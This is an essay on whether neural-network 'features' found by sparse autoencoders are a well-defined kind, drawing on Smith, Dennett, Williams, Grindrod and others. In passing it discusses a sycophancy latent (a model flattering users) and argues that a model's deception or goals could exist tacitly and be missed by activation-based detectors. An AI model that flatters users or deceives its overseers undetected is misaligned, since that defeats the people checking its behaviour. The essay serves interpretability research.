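A list of active concepts doesn't show which concepts belong together. Suppose a text describes where two people live, and the active concepts are *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France*. Greg might live in Italy and Maria in France, or the other way round. With three people and three countries, there are six possible pairings. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues, who found that concepts that belong together share values in a separate "binding subspace" of the activations. The network can therefore record who lives where, even though someone with only the list of concepts couldn't work it out.

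Some latents may not represent anything in the way that the word "cat" does. The same SAE has one for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent might reflect a trait of the model instead of something the model represents. Another latent is supposed to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe, which is closer to a proposition, and a latent for the model's uncertainty would be closer to an attitude. Chalmers suggests using "feature" neutrally for all interpretable units. This is a sensible convention, but it makes features a mixed group, so a single rule for deciding when two features are the same probably won't work for all of them.

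A realist can fairly reply that words are real units even though they are only parts of sentences, and Chalmers calls the results for concepts impressive. His point counts against treating features as a single kind and against reading a list of concepts as an account of what a model believes or wants, but it does not show that the concepts are poorly defined. However, some attitudes may not appear in activations. A belief that a system is not currently using would be stored in its weights, and the SAEs he discusses only process activations.

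### Loose terms in a young science

Elhage and colleagues thought it was important "to not prematurely attach to a definition", and they cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how research changes definitions. Lakatos's main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians had to decide whether the hollow cube was the kind of solid they had meant. They arrived at better definitions by working through such cases, and could hardly have written them beforehand.

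The usual comparison is with the biological cell. Robert Hooke introduced the term in 1665 for the empty compartments he saw in cork, which were formed by the walls of dead cells. Biologists had a general theory of cells by 1839, but it was wrong about how new cells form. The word was useful throughout, so features could also turn out to be a well-defined kind even though nobody can define them yet.

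Two microscopists who disagreed about what cells were could still look at the same slide and largely agree on where one cell ended and the next began. Interpretability researchers have some shared examples of this sort, such as the curve detectors that appear in many vision models. In language models, however, they mostly rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the boundaries between an SAE's latents depend partly on its training. Disagreement about the definition is more serious when researchers have no other way to see the boundaries.

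Some research does not need a precise definition of "feature". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* takes as given a set of features and the logic that connects them, and proves results about how a network could carry out this logic in superposition. Someone who finds a latent that helps predict a model's mistakes can also use it without deciding whether it is a feature.

A loose definition does harm when people use evidence for a feature in one sense to support a claim about features in another. Joshi and colleagues describe a case involving BERT, an earlier language model. A simple classifier could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers used, BERT's ability to model language hardly changed. So part of speech is a feature of BERT if a feature only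 has to be readable from the activations, but apparently not if the model has to rely on it. Someone told only that BERT "has a part-of-speech feature" might reasonably expect that removing it would affect how well BERT models language.

Counting features also requires a definition, even though finding examples often doesn't. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* reports that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, but that the true number is poorly understood. We can't assess such a figure without knowing whether it counts latents, directions or contents. Claims that a feature is absent also depend on the definition. "This model has no feature for deception" could mean that one dictionary has no such latent, that no direction predicts deception, or that no structure of any shape does. An SAE could directly establish only the first.

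## The objection that networks compute much without explicit features

A language model may encode knowledge that no single feature represents. A researcher who searched the model for such a feature would find nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Smith raised this possibility in August 2024, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He also doubted that each feature a network does contain has a single meaning. Smith was working on SAEs himself and hoped they would succeed, but he argued against expecting a long enough list of features to explain a model completely.

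### Two assumptions behind a complete catalogue

That expectation combines two claims. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that nearly all features are directions, and what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption holds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both are true, a list of every direction with its meaning covers everything the network computes with. The weights, which determine how the directions affect one another, would complete the description.

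Either assumption could be true without the other:

| | Every direction has one human meaning | Some directions have no such meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong form true | The catalogue describes the whole computation | The catalogue is complete, but people cannot understand all of it |
| Strong form false | People can understand the catalogue, but it is incomplete | The catalogue is incomplete, and people cannot understand all of it |

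Smith was unsure how many researchers would explicitly defend both assumptions, but he thought common practice relied on them. For example, researchers often judge an SAE by how many of its latents they can explain from the text that activates them. Anthropic's researchers had also speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million latents in their largest SAE. Smith thought a major reason for such estimates was that models can output facts for which nobody has found a latent. This is good evidence of missing features only if a model needs a direction for every fact it can output. If it can produce facts in another way, a wider SAE may never have latents for them.

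A wider dictionary may also explain less, because with enough latents an SAE could have one for each piece of training data. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

### Simple concepts and loop counters

The monosemanticity assumption depends on a standard for what counts as one meaning, and Smith doubts that such a standard exists. For example, "dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a network might recognize dogs before greyhounds or greyhounds before dogs. Smith asks whether any English word has only one meaning, and whether we would expect everything in an insect's mind to match a simple concept. He accepts that one direction can be closer than another to having a single meaning, so researchers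 can still compare latents without an absolute standard.

A realist could reply that what counts as one unit depends on how the network computes, whatever English speakers think. This is reasonable, but it gives up the monosemanticity assumption, since something that functions as a single unit in the network might look like a strange mixture to us.

Smith's other example, a variable that counts how often an internal procedure has run, is a problem for the assumption even if we know exactly what a simple concept is. A researcher who tried to label this variable by collecting the inputs on which it reached 3 might find that they have nothing in common, and would have to understand the procedure to understand the variable.

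Nobody in the discussion of Smith's post gave an example of a counter of this kind in a language model. Smith mentions a feature for the nth item in a list, but that feature still describes the text. He would nevertheless be surprised if models had no purely internal variables, because their computations would then have to be very shallow.

### Meaning as use

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the meaning of a word is usually its use in the language. Smith argues that the meaning of a direction in a network similarly depends on what the rest of the network does with it, which may differ between contexts. He noticed a possible case in Pythia, a family of small language models. In a sentence such as "The dogs that chased the cat are tired", the verb has to agree with "dogs", not "cat". Several latents seemed to help with this by tracking whether a noun was singular or plural,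 but many of them seemed to have a more specific role on the texts that activated them most strongly. The observation was informal, and the latents might have had the specific meaning in every context, with the network using it as a clue to whether a noun was singular or plural.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of context more systematically, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and added examples of reversed answers. After a few turns, the false answers scored higher along this direction than the true ones.

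The direction may have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore included opposite-day prompts when they looked for a new direction, so that it would separate true from false whichever answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. Answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, scored roughly the same as before. But for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the answers that the researchers counted as false now scored higher than those they counted as true.

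The direction may have kept a single meaning throughout, such as "true according to the character that the model is playing". If its meaning had changed, the answers about science should have reversed too. Lampinen and colleagues also consider role-playing a possible explanation. In that case, the label "true" would still have been wrong because it was too simple, but a more precise fixed label could work.

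Another result from Lampinen and colleagues is closer to Smith's claim, because it concerns what the network does with a direction. Pushing activations along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. They warn that this is a problem for SAEs, which rely on the assumption that an internal representation means the same thing throughout a text. But they found their directions by training a classifier on labelled answers, so SAE latents may be either more or less stable than these directions.

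### Whether latents have meanings one at a time

A latent's meaning might also depend on its relations to other latents and to words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a version of holism, the view that expressions mean what they do because of their relations to other expressions. Language models represent each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. On Grindrod's view, the meaning of "king" depends on its having neighbours such as "queen" and "prince", rather than on its exact position. Two models therefore capture its meaning in the same way to the extent that they give it the same neighbours.

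SAEs don't establish the rival view that the meaning of "king" is a combination of parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. An SAE rebuilds activations by adding up latents, but Grindrod shows with an analogy that the latents need not be parts of the meaning. Suppose we print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock of strips, but a strip would not be part of what a word means.

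He then looks at which latents are active on real text. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the main ones were:

- a latent for forms of "grow", at 45 per cent of its maximum
- a latent for words that predict "me" or "myself", at 15 per cent
- a latent for verbs ending in "-ing", at 12 per cent
- a latent for verbs connected with the body, at 8 per cent

The latent for "grow" supplies almost all the meaning, so the word hardly breaks down into simpler parts. Grindrod calls the example cherry-picked, but he chose it because it had few active latents, which should have favoured the rival view. He also sampled 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B at random. They included latents for references to salt, references to air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code, which seem too specific to be building blocks for other meanings.

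Grindrod thinks that the way researchers build and label dictionaries suggests atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others. Each latent gets its own label, and the list of labels shows little about how latents are related. He prefers to treat latents as further items in the holist's network, alongside words. He notes in support that latents with similar meanings tend to have similar directions. But an atomist would also expect this if the model gives similar directions to things that are already similar in meaning, so the evidence is compatible with holism but doesn't favour it much.

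The holist picture also needs latents to be countable. Between any two directions there is another, which threatens to give the network infinitely many of them. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is plausible, but it is an intuition about meaning, and a realist would want evidence that the directions in between function differently in the model itself. Holism also makes it harder to say when two latents are the same. In a wider dictionary, a latent has new neighbours even if its direction and effects are unchanged, so a holist has to say how many neighbours can change before the latent's meaning changes.

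### Knowledge that is never written down

Smith objects to the strong form because a network may have knowledge for which it has no direction. He takes this argument from "Styles of Mental Representation", a 1983 essay in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". A representation is explicit if some part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet might hold a price. It is tacit if the system is merely disposed to behave in the right way. In an earlier essay, Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful for predicting the program's moves, although nothing in its memory or code had that content.

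Dennett's argument is based on a regress. To explain how a player finds a legal move, we might suppose that the player pictures the board. But the player then has to find a legal move on the pictured board, which is almost the same problem. At some point, the system has to do the right thing without consulting a further representation. Similarly, Smith argues that saying a network recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't fully explain how it does so. We would still need to know how the network computes the feature, and detecting the letters of the Arabic alphabet is very different from responding to Arabic grammar.

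The regress shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. A network could have explicit features for almost everything we care about and rely on tacit knowledge only for elementary steps, such as adding two numbers.

Smith's chess example suggests that tacit knowledge can extend much further. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. In a greatly simplified version, a program has to choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

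| Move | Value at first glance | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Value if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The network initially rates B higher than A. The search finds that B allows a strong reply, so the program plays A. Its final numbers, 0.6 and 0.2, record this new ranking but not the reason for it. In a tree this small, we could read the reason from the 0.2 in the table. But if the search covers hundreds of thousands of positions, the ranking may depend on all of them in a way that has no shorter summary. The reason is then a fact about the whole search, and the program does not need to store it separately.

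AlphaZero does store some things explicitly. Smith accepts that researchers can read certain judgements about positions from its network, and that some variable presumably records the move it chooses. He would also be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. The example shows that a capable system can have tacit reasons, but we can't use it to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Goals could be tacit too, which is one reason the argument matters for safety. Bacteria, for example, behave much as if they were trying to reproduce as widely as possible, without representing this aim.

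### Replies to Smith

A realist can distinguish the rules of a computation from the data it works on. A chess network may have no representation of how knights move, but it would be hard to play well without representing where the knights are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave Dennett a similar answer in the 1980s, arguing that a mind's rules may be tacit but the contents of its thoughts must be explicit. This distinction limits the objection somewhat, but a preference for one thing over another is neither a rule of chess nor part of the position, and it is the kind of thing we might want to find in a model.

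One commenter on Smith's post argued that networks should tend to form directions wherever they make decisions. If a network outputs yes on one side of a flat boundary in activation space and no on the other, the direction perpendicular to the boundary encodes the answer. Smith agreed that directions are easy for a network to use, but thought that only experiments could show how common they are. The argument also applies better to the outcome of a decision than to the reasons behind it, and Smith had already accepted that outcomes are often explicit.

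Smith and a co-author returned to the subject in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, arguing that researchers do not yet understand how a model's beliefs and intentions, as we describe them, relate to its algorithms. In the comments, Smith accepted that some of these states may correspond to something simple inside a model. One possible example is the direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. He objected to assuming that every state of interest has such a direction, but conceded that he might have been too confident that deception was unlikely to have one.

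In a later review of his original post, Smith wrote that he should have called the strong hypothesis wrong, because the regress had probably always been fatal to versions that included the monosemanticity assumption. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, he asked, how does the feature understand it? This is too quick as an argument against features in general, because a feature does not have to understand anything as long as it has the right effects on later steps. Smith considers it more defensible to claim that networks mainly compute with directions, whatever these mean, although he doubts this too.

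He also qualified his earlier support for the weak form. His evidence was that researchers can often find a direction for something, and he granted that getting from that to the weak form as he had stated it was a bit of a leap.

### Telling tacit knowledge from a missing feature

Suppose a network always moves its knights legally, but researchers have found no SAE latent for the rule. The network may follow the rule without representing it explicitly, or the SAE may have missed the explicit representation. Testing the network's play would not show which is true. As Smith pointed out in the comments on his post, a program can perform the same task of ranking chess moves by applying an explicit rule, by searching or by using a neural network. Training a wider SAE could reveal an explicit rule but could never rule one out, since an even wider SAE might find one.

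Even if a classifier can detect a rule from a network's activations, the network may not represent that rule explicitly. For example, a program might look for faults in an electrical circuit and test the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. An observer who sees it testing the capacitors can infer that the power supply works, but the program need not have stored this fact. Similarly, the classifier might succeed because the rule has affected the activations, even if no part of them stands for the rule.

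Smith suggested looking instead for a structure that clearly does something useful in the computation but does not fit a description in terms of directions. Another commenter thought that transformers already contain obvious examples in the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each activation. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that, on the superposition picture, these blocks approximately compute with directions, and whatever does not fit is noise. An experiment would therefore have to show that the part that does not fit systematically affects the model's answers. It would also need a fixed definition of "feature", so that a defender could not rescue the hypothesis by making the word vaguer.

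Interventions could provide such evidence. If a network stores the knight rule in one place, a change there should alter knight moves in every kind of position. If the rule is tacit in many separate mechanisms, changing one of them should affect only some positions. Failing to find a change that affects every kind of position would prove little, though. One commenter reported that steering models along a direction had worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that models don't represent those concepts linearly. But the researchers might have used the wrong directions. A stronger result would be to identify the separate mechanisms and show that together they account for the network's legal knight moves.

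The same commenter wondered whether someone could build a toy network in which some knowledge was only tacit. Such a network would help test the methods as well as the theory. Its builders would know that it contained no explicit rule, so they could check whether an SAE still returned a latent that looked like one.

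## The view that the right decomposition depends on the purpose

A network could have explicit internal variables and still have no single correct list of features, because there might be several good ways to divide it up. Williams and colleagues defend this view, called pluralism. They object to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they find in talk of ground-truth features and of carving networks at their joints. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them predict, explain and change what a network does. A decomposition that is useful for controlling a model's outputs might be much less useful for detecting deception.

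### Levels of mechanism and cross-cutting models

Williams and colleagues draw on two ideas from the philosophy of science. One is Carl Craver's account of levels. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organized to produce some phenomenon, and its parts often have mechanisms of their own. One biologist studying a brain circuit can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic event, while another studies how the neuron fires and finds ion channels that open and close. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the biologist wants to know.

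A realist can accept all of this. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so a description of the channels and a description of the neurons are compatible. A network could similarly have one correct set of features at each level.

The other idea, Sandra Mitchell's explanatory pluralism, is harder for a realist to accept. Mitchell holds that understanding something often requires several models that cut across one another. For example, a census can divide the same people by age or by occupation, and neither division is a finer version of the other. Combining them gives groups such as "nurses in their forties", but the longer list is less useful to someone who only cares about age.

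Pluralism changes how we should react when an SAE's latents split into more specific ones in a wider dictionary. Williams and colleagues think this troubles researchers because they assume there is a correct level of detail. If there is no such level, splitting is no more of a problem than the discovery of ion channels inside neurons. But the comparison with biology can't rule out that splitting results from a faulty method, so we still need to know whether the coarse and fine latents both correspond to something the network does.

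### One classifier, three descriptions

A small image classifier shows how descriptions can differ. It sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and researchers have examined its behaviour on twenty pictures. One layer holds a number c for colour (1 for blue, −1 for red) and a number s for shape (1 for an egg, −1 for a cube). The next layer computes four scores, and the network outputs the type with the highest:

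- blue egg: c + s
- blue cube: c − s
- red egg: −c + s
- red cube: −c − s

An ordinary blue egg has c = 1 and s = 1, so "blue egg" scores 2 and the next-highest scores are 0. Real images would also have minor properties, such as a furry or translucent surface, but we can suppose colour and shape account for most of the network's behaviour.

Researchers could describe the layer in terms of two properties (colour and shape), four types of object, or a list of the twenty pictures and the network's response to each. All three descriptions fit the twenty pictures, but they differ on new cases:

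| Test | Two properties | Four types | Twenty cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the twenty pictures | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A new, ordinary blue egg | Blue egg | Blue egg | No prediction |
| A purplish egg with c = 0.1 and s = 1 | Blue egg, by only 1.1 to 0.9 | Blue egg, as clearly as any other | No prediction |
| A blue cube after a researcher lowers c by 2 | Red cube | No prediction | No prediction |

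The description by types makes no prediction in the last case because it does not mention colour. Someone who compared the activations for the four types would notice that blue eggs differ from red eggs in the same way that blue cubes differ from red cubes, but they would then have rediscovered the colour variable. In this network, the two properties explain why the description by types works, not the other way round. This is a fact about the weights and does not depend on what the description is used for.

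The other descriptions still have uses. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and test a few from each. If the network's internal activity is similar within each type of object and different between types, a researcher can likewise test four kinds of case instead of every possible picture. But the purplish egg shows that the researcher has to check this first. Lowering c by 0.2 would make the network label it a red egg, while an ordinary blue egg would keep its label. A list of cases can also be enough if it covers every possible input. It may even be the right level of detail for facts a model has memorized, such as celebrities' birth dates.

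The best description can also depend on the network. Suppose the classifier were part of a larger network that recorded an extra property found only in blue eggs. The four types would then no longer lie in one plane, and describing them by colour and shape alone would lose information. An SAE might then learn a latent for each of the four types, or even for each picture if it were wide enough. So when two descriptions each do best in a different setting, the reason may be a difference between the networks rather than between the researchers' purposes.

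### A computation that researchers described three times

In the egg example, we chose the weights ourselves. With a trained network, researchers have to work out the variables, which can take several attempts even when the network is very small. For example, they have given three different descriptions of the central step in the network that learned modular addition.

To add two numbers, which it represents as angles a and b, the network needs the cosine of a + b:

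cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side requires multiplication, but each neuron in the relevant layer can only add up weighted inputs and apply a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. Nanda and colleagues explained the network in 2023 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They checked this layer on every possible input and concluded that it multiplied the sines and cosines, but they did not explain how.

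One of them later suggested a method based on squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For example, 3 × 5 = 64/4 − 4/4 = 15. Neurons of this type can approximate a square with a series of straight lines, so the layer could approximate both squares and subtract one from the other.

The third account came from a later paper, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, which found that the layer was approximating an integral. A simplified version, with θ = a + b and φ running once around the circle, is:

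∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ cos θ

Each neuron handles one value of φ, and their sum approximates the area under the curve. When θ is 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

This history supports pluralism only in part. The first and third accounts are compatible, because the first describes what the layer computes and the third describes how. The first is enough to predict the network's answers, and explaining what a single neuron contributes requires the third. But the account based on squares conflicted with the one based on the integral. It required some neurons to respond to sums and others to differences, whereas the integral requires neurons spread around a circle of angles. Researchers settled which was right by examining the network, as a realist would expect.

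The history is also a reason for caution about larger models. Researchers can claim most confidently to have found a network's true variables in small networks trained on mathematical tasks like this one. Even there, a description that was correct for every input did not explain how the network computed its answers.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that features depend on our purposes can mean at least three things. On the mildest reading, a network contains several objective structures, and our purposes only determine which of them we describe. A road map and a geological map of the same valley are both accurate, and the roads and rocks are the same whoever reads the maps. The question "How many features does this network have?" would then have a definite answer, but only once someone specified which structure they meant. The egg classifier fits this reading well.

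A stronger claim is that features are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. A pattern is real in this sense if describing a system in terms of it is much more compact, and more useful for prediction, than any lower-level description. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that each turn on or off at every step depending on their own state and how many of their eight neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells that are on, known as gliders, return to their original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To predict where a glider will be after 400 steps on an otherwise empty 200-by-200 grid, we could update all 40,000 cells 400 times, which is 16 million updates, or we could divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally, provided it does not reach the edge.

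*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a similar standard, on which good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. It follows Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also require an explanation to refer to real entities and concede that it is unclear what test would show that a feature is one. For a realist, successful compression is evidence that features exist. Dennett needs no further test, because on his view for features to exist is just for them to be indispensable to that success.

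Compression can favour one division over another. If a network handles ten independent yes-or-no properties, we can describe it with ten variables or with 1,024 types of object, one for each combination. The ten variables are more compact. But if only a dozen combinations occur, a list of twelve types is about as short. Purpose also matters, because shorter descriptions are usually less accurate and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

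The most sceptical claim is that features are observer-relative. The philosopher John Searle used this term for things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way. A banknote has its mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people accept it as money. Searle argued that computation is also observer-relative. If he was right, and features are the variables of a computation, a network has features only in relation to someone who interprets it.

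Philosophers disagree along similar lines about scientific models, such as climate models. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, distinguishes substantive accounts of what makes something a model of its target from deflationary ones. On most substantive accounts, users decide what each part of the model stands for, but an objective relation such as similarity explains why they can learn about the target from the model. Deflationary accounts appeal only to the practices scientists use to justify their conclusions. Kieval warns that extending a deflationary account to ordinary neural networks could trivialize the notion of drawing inferences from a model. The notion of a feature could likewise become trivial if it covered any description that anyone found useful.

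### Whether anything can count as computing anything

Searle's claim is close to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock passes through four physical states, r1 to r4, as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. Putnam argued in 1988 that, by this method, any ordinary physical object implements any program of a certain simple type. Searle wrote a few years later that the wall behind him would count as running the word processor WordStar.

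The same trick can generate features. If the egg classifier produces a different activation for each of the twenty pictures, we can split the pictures into two groups however we like and define a variable that is "on" for one group. There are 2²⁰ such variables, more than a million. If some of the photographs were taken on a Tuesday, one variable matches "taken on a Tuesday" exactly, even though the network has no information about dates.

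The standard reply is that a system implements a program only if it would also have gone through the right states under other conditions, for example if it had received a different input in state A. Putnam's definition doesn't require anything of the rock under those other conditions. Similarly, the Tuesday variable would be useless for the twenty-first picture, and changing it would have no systematic effect on the output. The colour and shape variables would pass both tests.

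David Chalmers showed in 1996 that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could count as running simple programs that take no input, even if we require that it would also have gone through the right states under other conditions. He therefore also required that a program's state have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

Interpretability researchers face a version of the same problem. In *Keeping it real* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière considers the worry that any network implements any algorithm if the mapping between them is elaborate enough. A formal result supports this worry when the mapping is unrestricted. Millière suggests allowing only fairly simple mappings, such as linear transformations of the activations combined with some grouping of states. He considers it more important to require that the proposed algorithm predict what the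 network will do under new interventions and on inputs unlike its training data.

These remedies rule out the Tuesday variable, but they still allow more than one description. In the earlier example of cars and cats, the sum and difference of c and k are a simple linear transformation of them, and they predict the effects of every intervention as well as c and k do. Someone also has to decide what counts as simple. A realist can base this on the network, since a later layer reads an activation through weighted sums and can easily use anything that a weighted sum recovers. This standard does not depend on an observer, so Searle's conclusion does not follow for networks. But c and k meet the standard and so do their sum and difference, so it does not pick out a unique decomposition.

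### The 2026 debate about real patterns

Millière was responding to Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which applied Dennett's idea to grammar. Futrell and Mahowald argued that notions such as "subject" and "agreement" are real patterns in language models. These notions help predict which words a model will produce, even if nobody built them in. For example, GPT-2 usually assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun.

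Millière agreed with most of this but thought that "real pattern" was too broad, because many stable statistical regularities would qualify. He argued that models implement particular algorithms, and that researchers can test for them by copying part of a model's activation on one sentence into its processing of another. If that part stores whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should change the verb exactly as the algorithm predicts. He based the test on causal abstraction, a framework that relates a simple description of a network to its detailed workings. Williams and colleagues mention the same framework as support for pluralism, because it allows descriptions at different levels to serve different goals. The framework is compatible with both views, since a network can pass the test for more than one algorithm.

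Nefdt and Ladyman (2026), in *The language of real patterns*, asked where the patterns are meant to be found. A pattern in the sentences a model produces is different from a pattern in how it produces them. They also stressed that real patterns depend on what would happen in other circumstances, and that several models can each capture part of this. Climate scientists, for instance, use models that contradict one another and serve different purposes. They also drew on the Game of Life, where simple rules produce complicated patterns. If language is similar, grammar might be the simple underlying system rather than the pattern that emerges from it, which would reverse Futrell and Mahowald's argument.

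In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) preferred a comparison with beliefs. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald concluded that a pattern can be real even if it does not match any single mechanism. They shared Millière's enthusiasm for interventions but were less confident that these would clearly identify one algorithm. They also warned that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not there.

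The comparison with beliefs weakens the case for realism about features based on real patterns. Dennett's chess program could show a real pattern of bringing its queen out early even though nothing in it represented this aim. Similarly, a model's behaviour might show a real pattern of deception even if a search of its activations found no representation of it. Real patterns support the claim that features are units inside a network only if they are in the activations and weights, and if describing the network in terms of them predicts how one layer affects the next.

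### Features as a cluster kind

Features might also have an objective basis without having sharp boundaries. Many philosophers think of biological species this way. Tigers share many properties, such as stripes, sharp teeth and a solitary way of life, but a tiger can lack any one of these and still be a tiger. The properties occur together because of common descent, interbreeding and similar environments. On this view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some such cause keeps together, and it can have borderline cases.

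On this view, features can be counted, but only approximately, as with bird species. Standard lists contain roughly 11,000 species of birds, while one 2016 estimate, which used a narrower definition of species, was about 18,000. Birds' ancestry and anatomy don't depend on which definition is used.

For features, the cluster might include the following:

- the activation extends along a direction when the input has a certain property
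- later layers use this information
- a change along the direction makes the model behave as if the property were present or absent
- different methods find much the same direction

Training could explain why these four characteristics occur together, because a network that benefits from detecting a property also benefits from weights that use the result. A direction with all four would be a clear case of a feature, and one with two or three would be borderline. A direction would be a poor example of a feature if a classifier could easily read information along it but the model hardly used that information.

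We should not infer that a category is a natural kind just because a program can classify things by it. *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* (Ward, 2026) uses cluster theories to argue that male and female brains are not natural kinds. Ward distinguishes scientific classification from supervised classification, in which people provide the labels and a program learns to reproduce them. A program might learn to sort brain scans by sex even if there were not two kinds of brain. Similarly, when a classifier is trained to detect a concept in a model's activations, people have already chosen the concept. Ward thinks that some methods that use no labels might help to identify natural kinds if scientists apply them cautiously. SAEs use no labels, although their designers still choose the dictionary's width and the penalty on active latents.

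The cluster view would allow features to pass a relaxed version of the three tests for a well-defined kind. Sameness would come in degrees, so "dog" and "greyhound" could be partly distinct, and a network would have an approximate number of features. The answers would still depend mainly on the network. But allowing vague boundaries does not help to choose between two precise descriptions, such as c and k or their sum and difference. The view also requires the properties in the cluster to occur together much more often than by chance, because of something in the network or its training. If the directions that are easy to read are often not the ones models use, "feature" would cover several loosely related things, and researchers would do better to give them different names.

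## Does sparsity pick out one set of features?

A realist can appeal to sparsity to justify describing activations with c and k, the strengths of "car" and "cat", rather than with their sum and difference. Both pairs reproduce the activations exactly, but c and k are zero more often. Suppose that a tenth of images contain a car and a tenth contain a cat, independently. On average, c and k then have 0.2 nonzero values per image between them. The sum and difference are both nonzero in almost every image that contains a car, a cat or both (19 per cent of images), so they have about 0.38.

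The same reasoning could settle the choice between larger dictionaries. If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, a dictionary made of mixtures of those directions will usually need more latents to reconstruct it. The sparsest accurate dictionary would then contain the directions on the list, and the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss would help find them. But this works only if the sparsest dictionary consists of units that the network uses, no other dictionary does equally well, and SAEs actually find it.

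### When the sparsest list is the wrong one

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, counting active features favours the nine combinations, even if the network uses the six simpler properties. Suppose the network stores each colour and shape along its own direction, and these six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is then the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction. Dictionary directions have length 1, so the direction for "blue square" is this sum divided by √2, and its latent needs a strength of √2 to reproduce the activation.

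| Dictionary | Latents | Active per image | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Neither dictionary leaves any reconstruction error, and the combinations also have a lower penalty if it is the sum of the latents' strengths (an L1 penalty). Learning separate colours and shapes helps an SAE with only six latents, because six combinations would leave three kinds of image without a latent. This advantage disappears with nine latents. The advantage of combining grows with the number of properties. For four properties, the L1 penalty is 4 with separate latents and √4 = 2 with a single combination.

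The penalty goes wrong because the number of active latents is a poor measure of simplicity. Picking one combination out of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Picking one colour and one shape takes the same number of bits, log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, but needs a dictionary of only six entries instead of nine. A realist could therefore prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, including the length of the dictionary. That might be a better rule, but it is different from choosing the sparsest description.

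### Dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues looked for compositions like "blue square" in real SAEs. Their first method, SAE stitching, adds latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent duplicates it.

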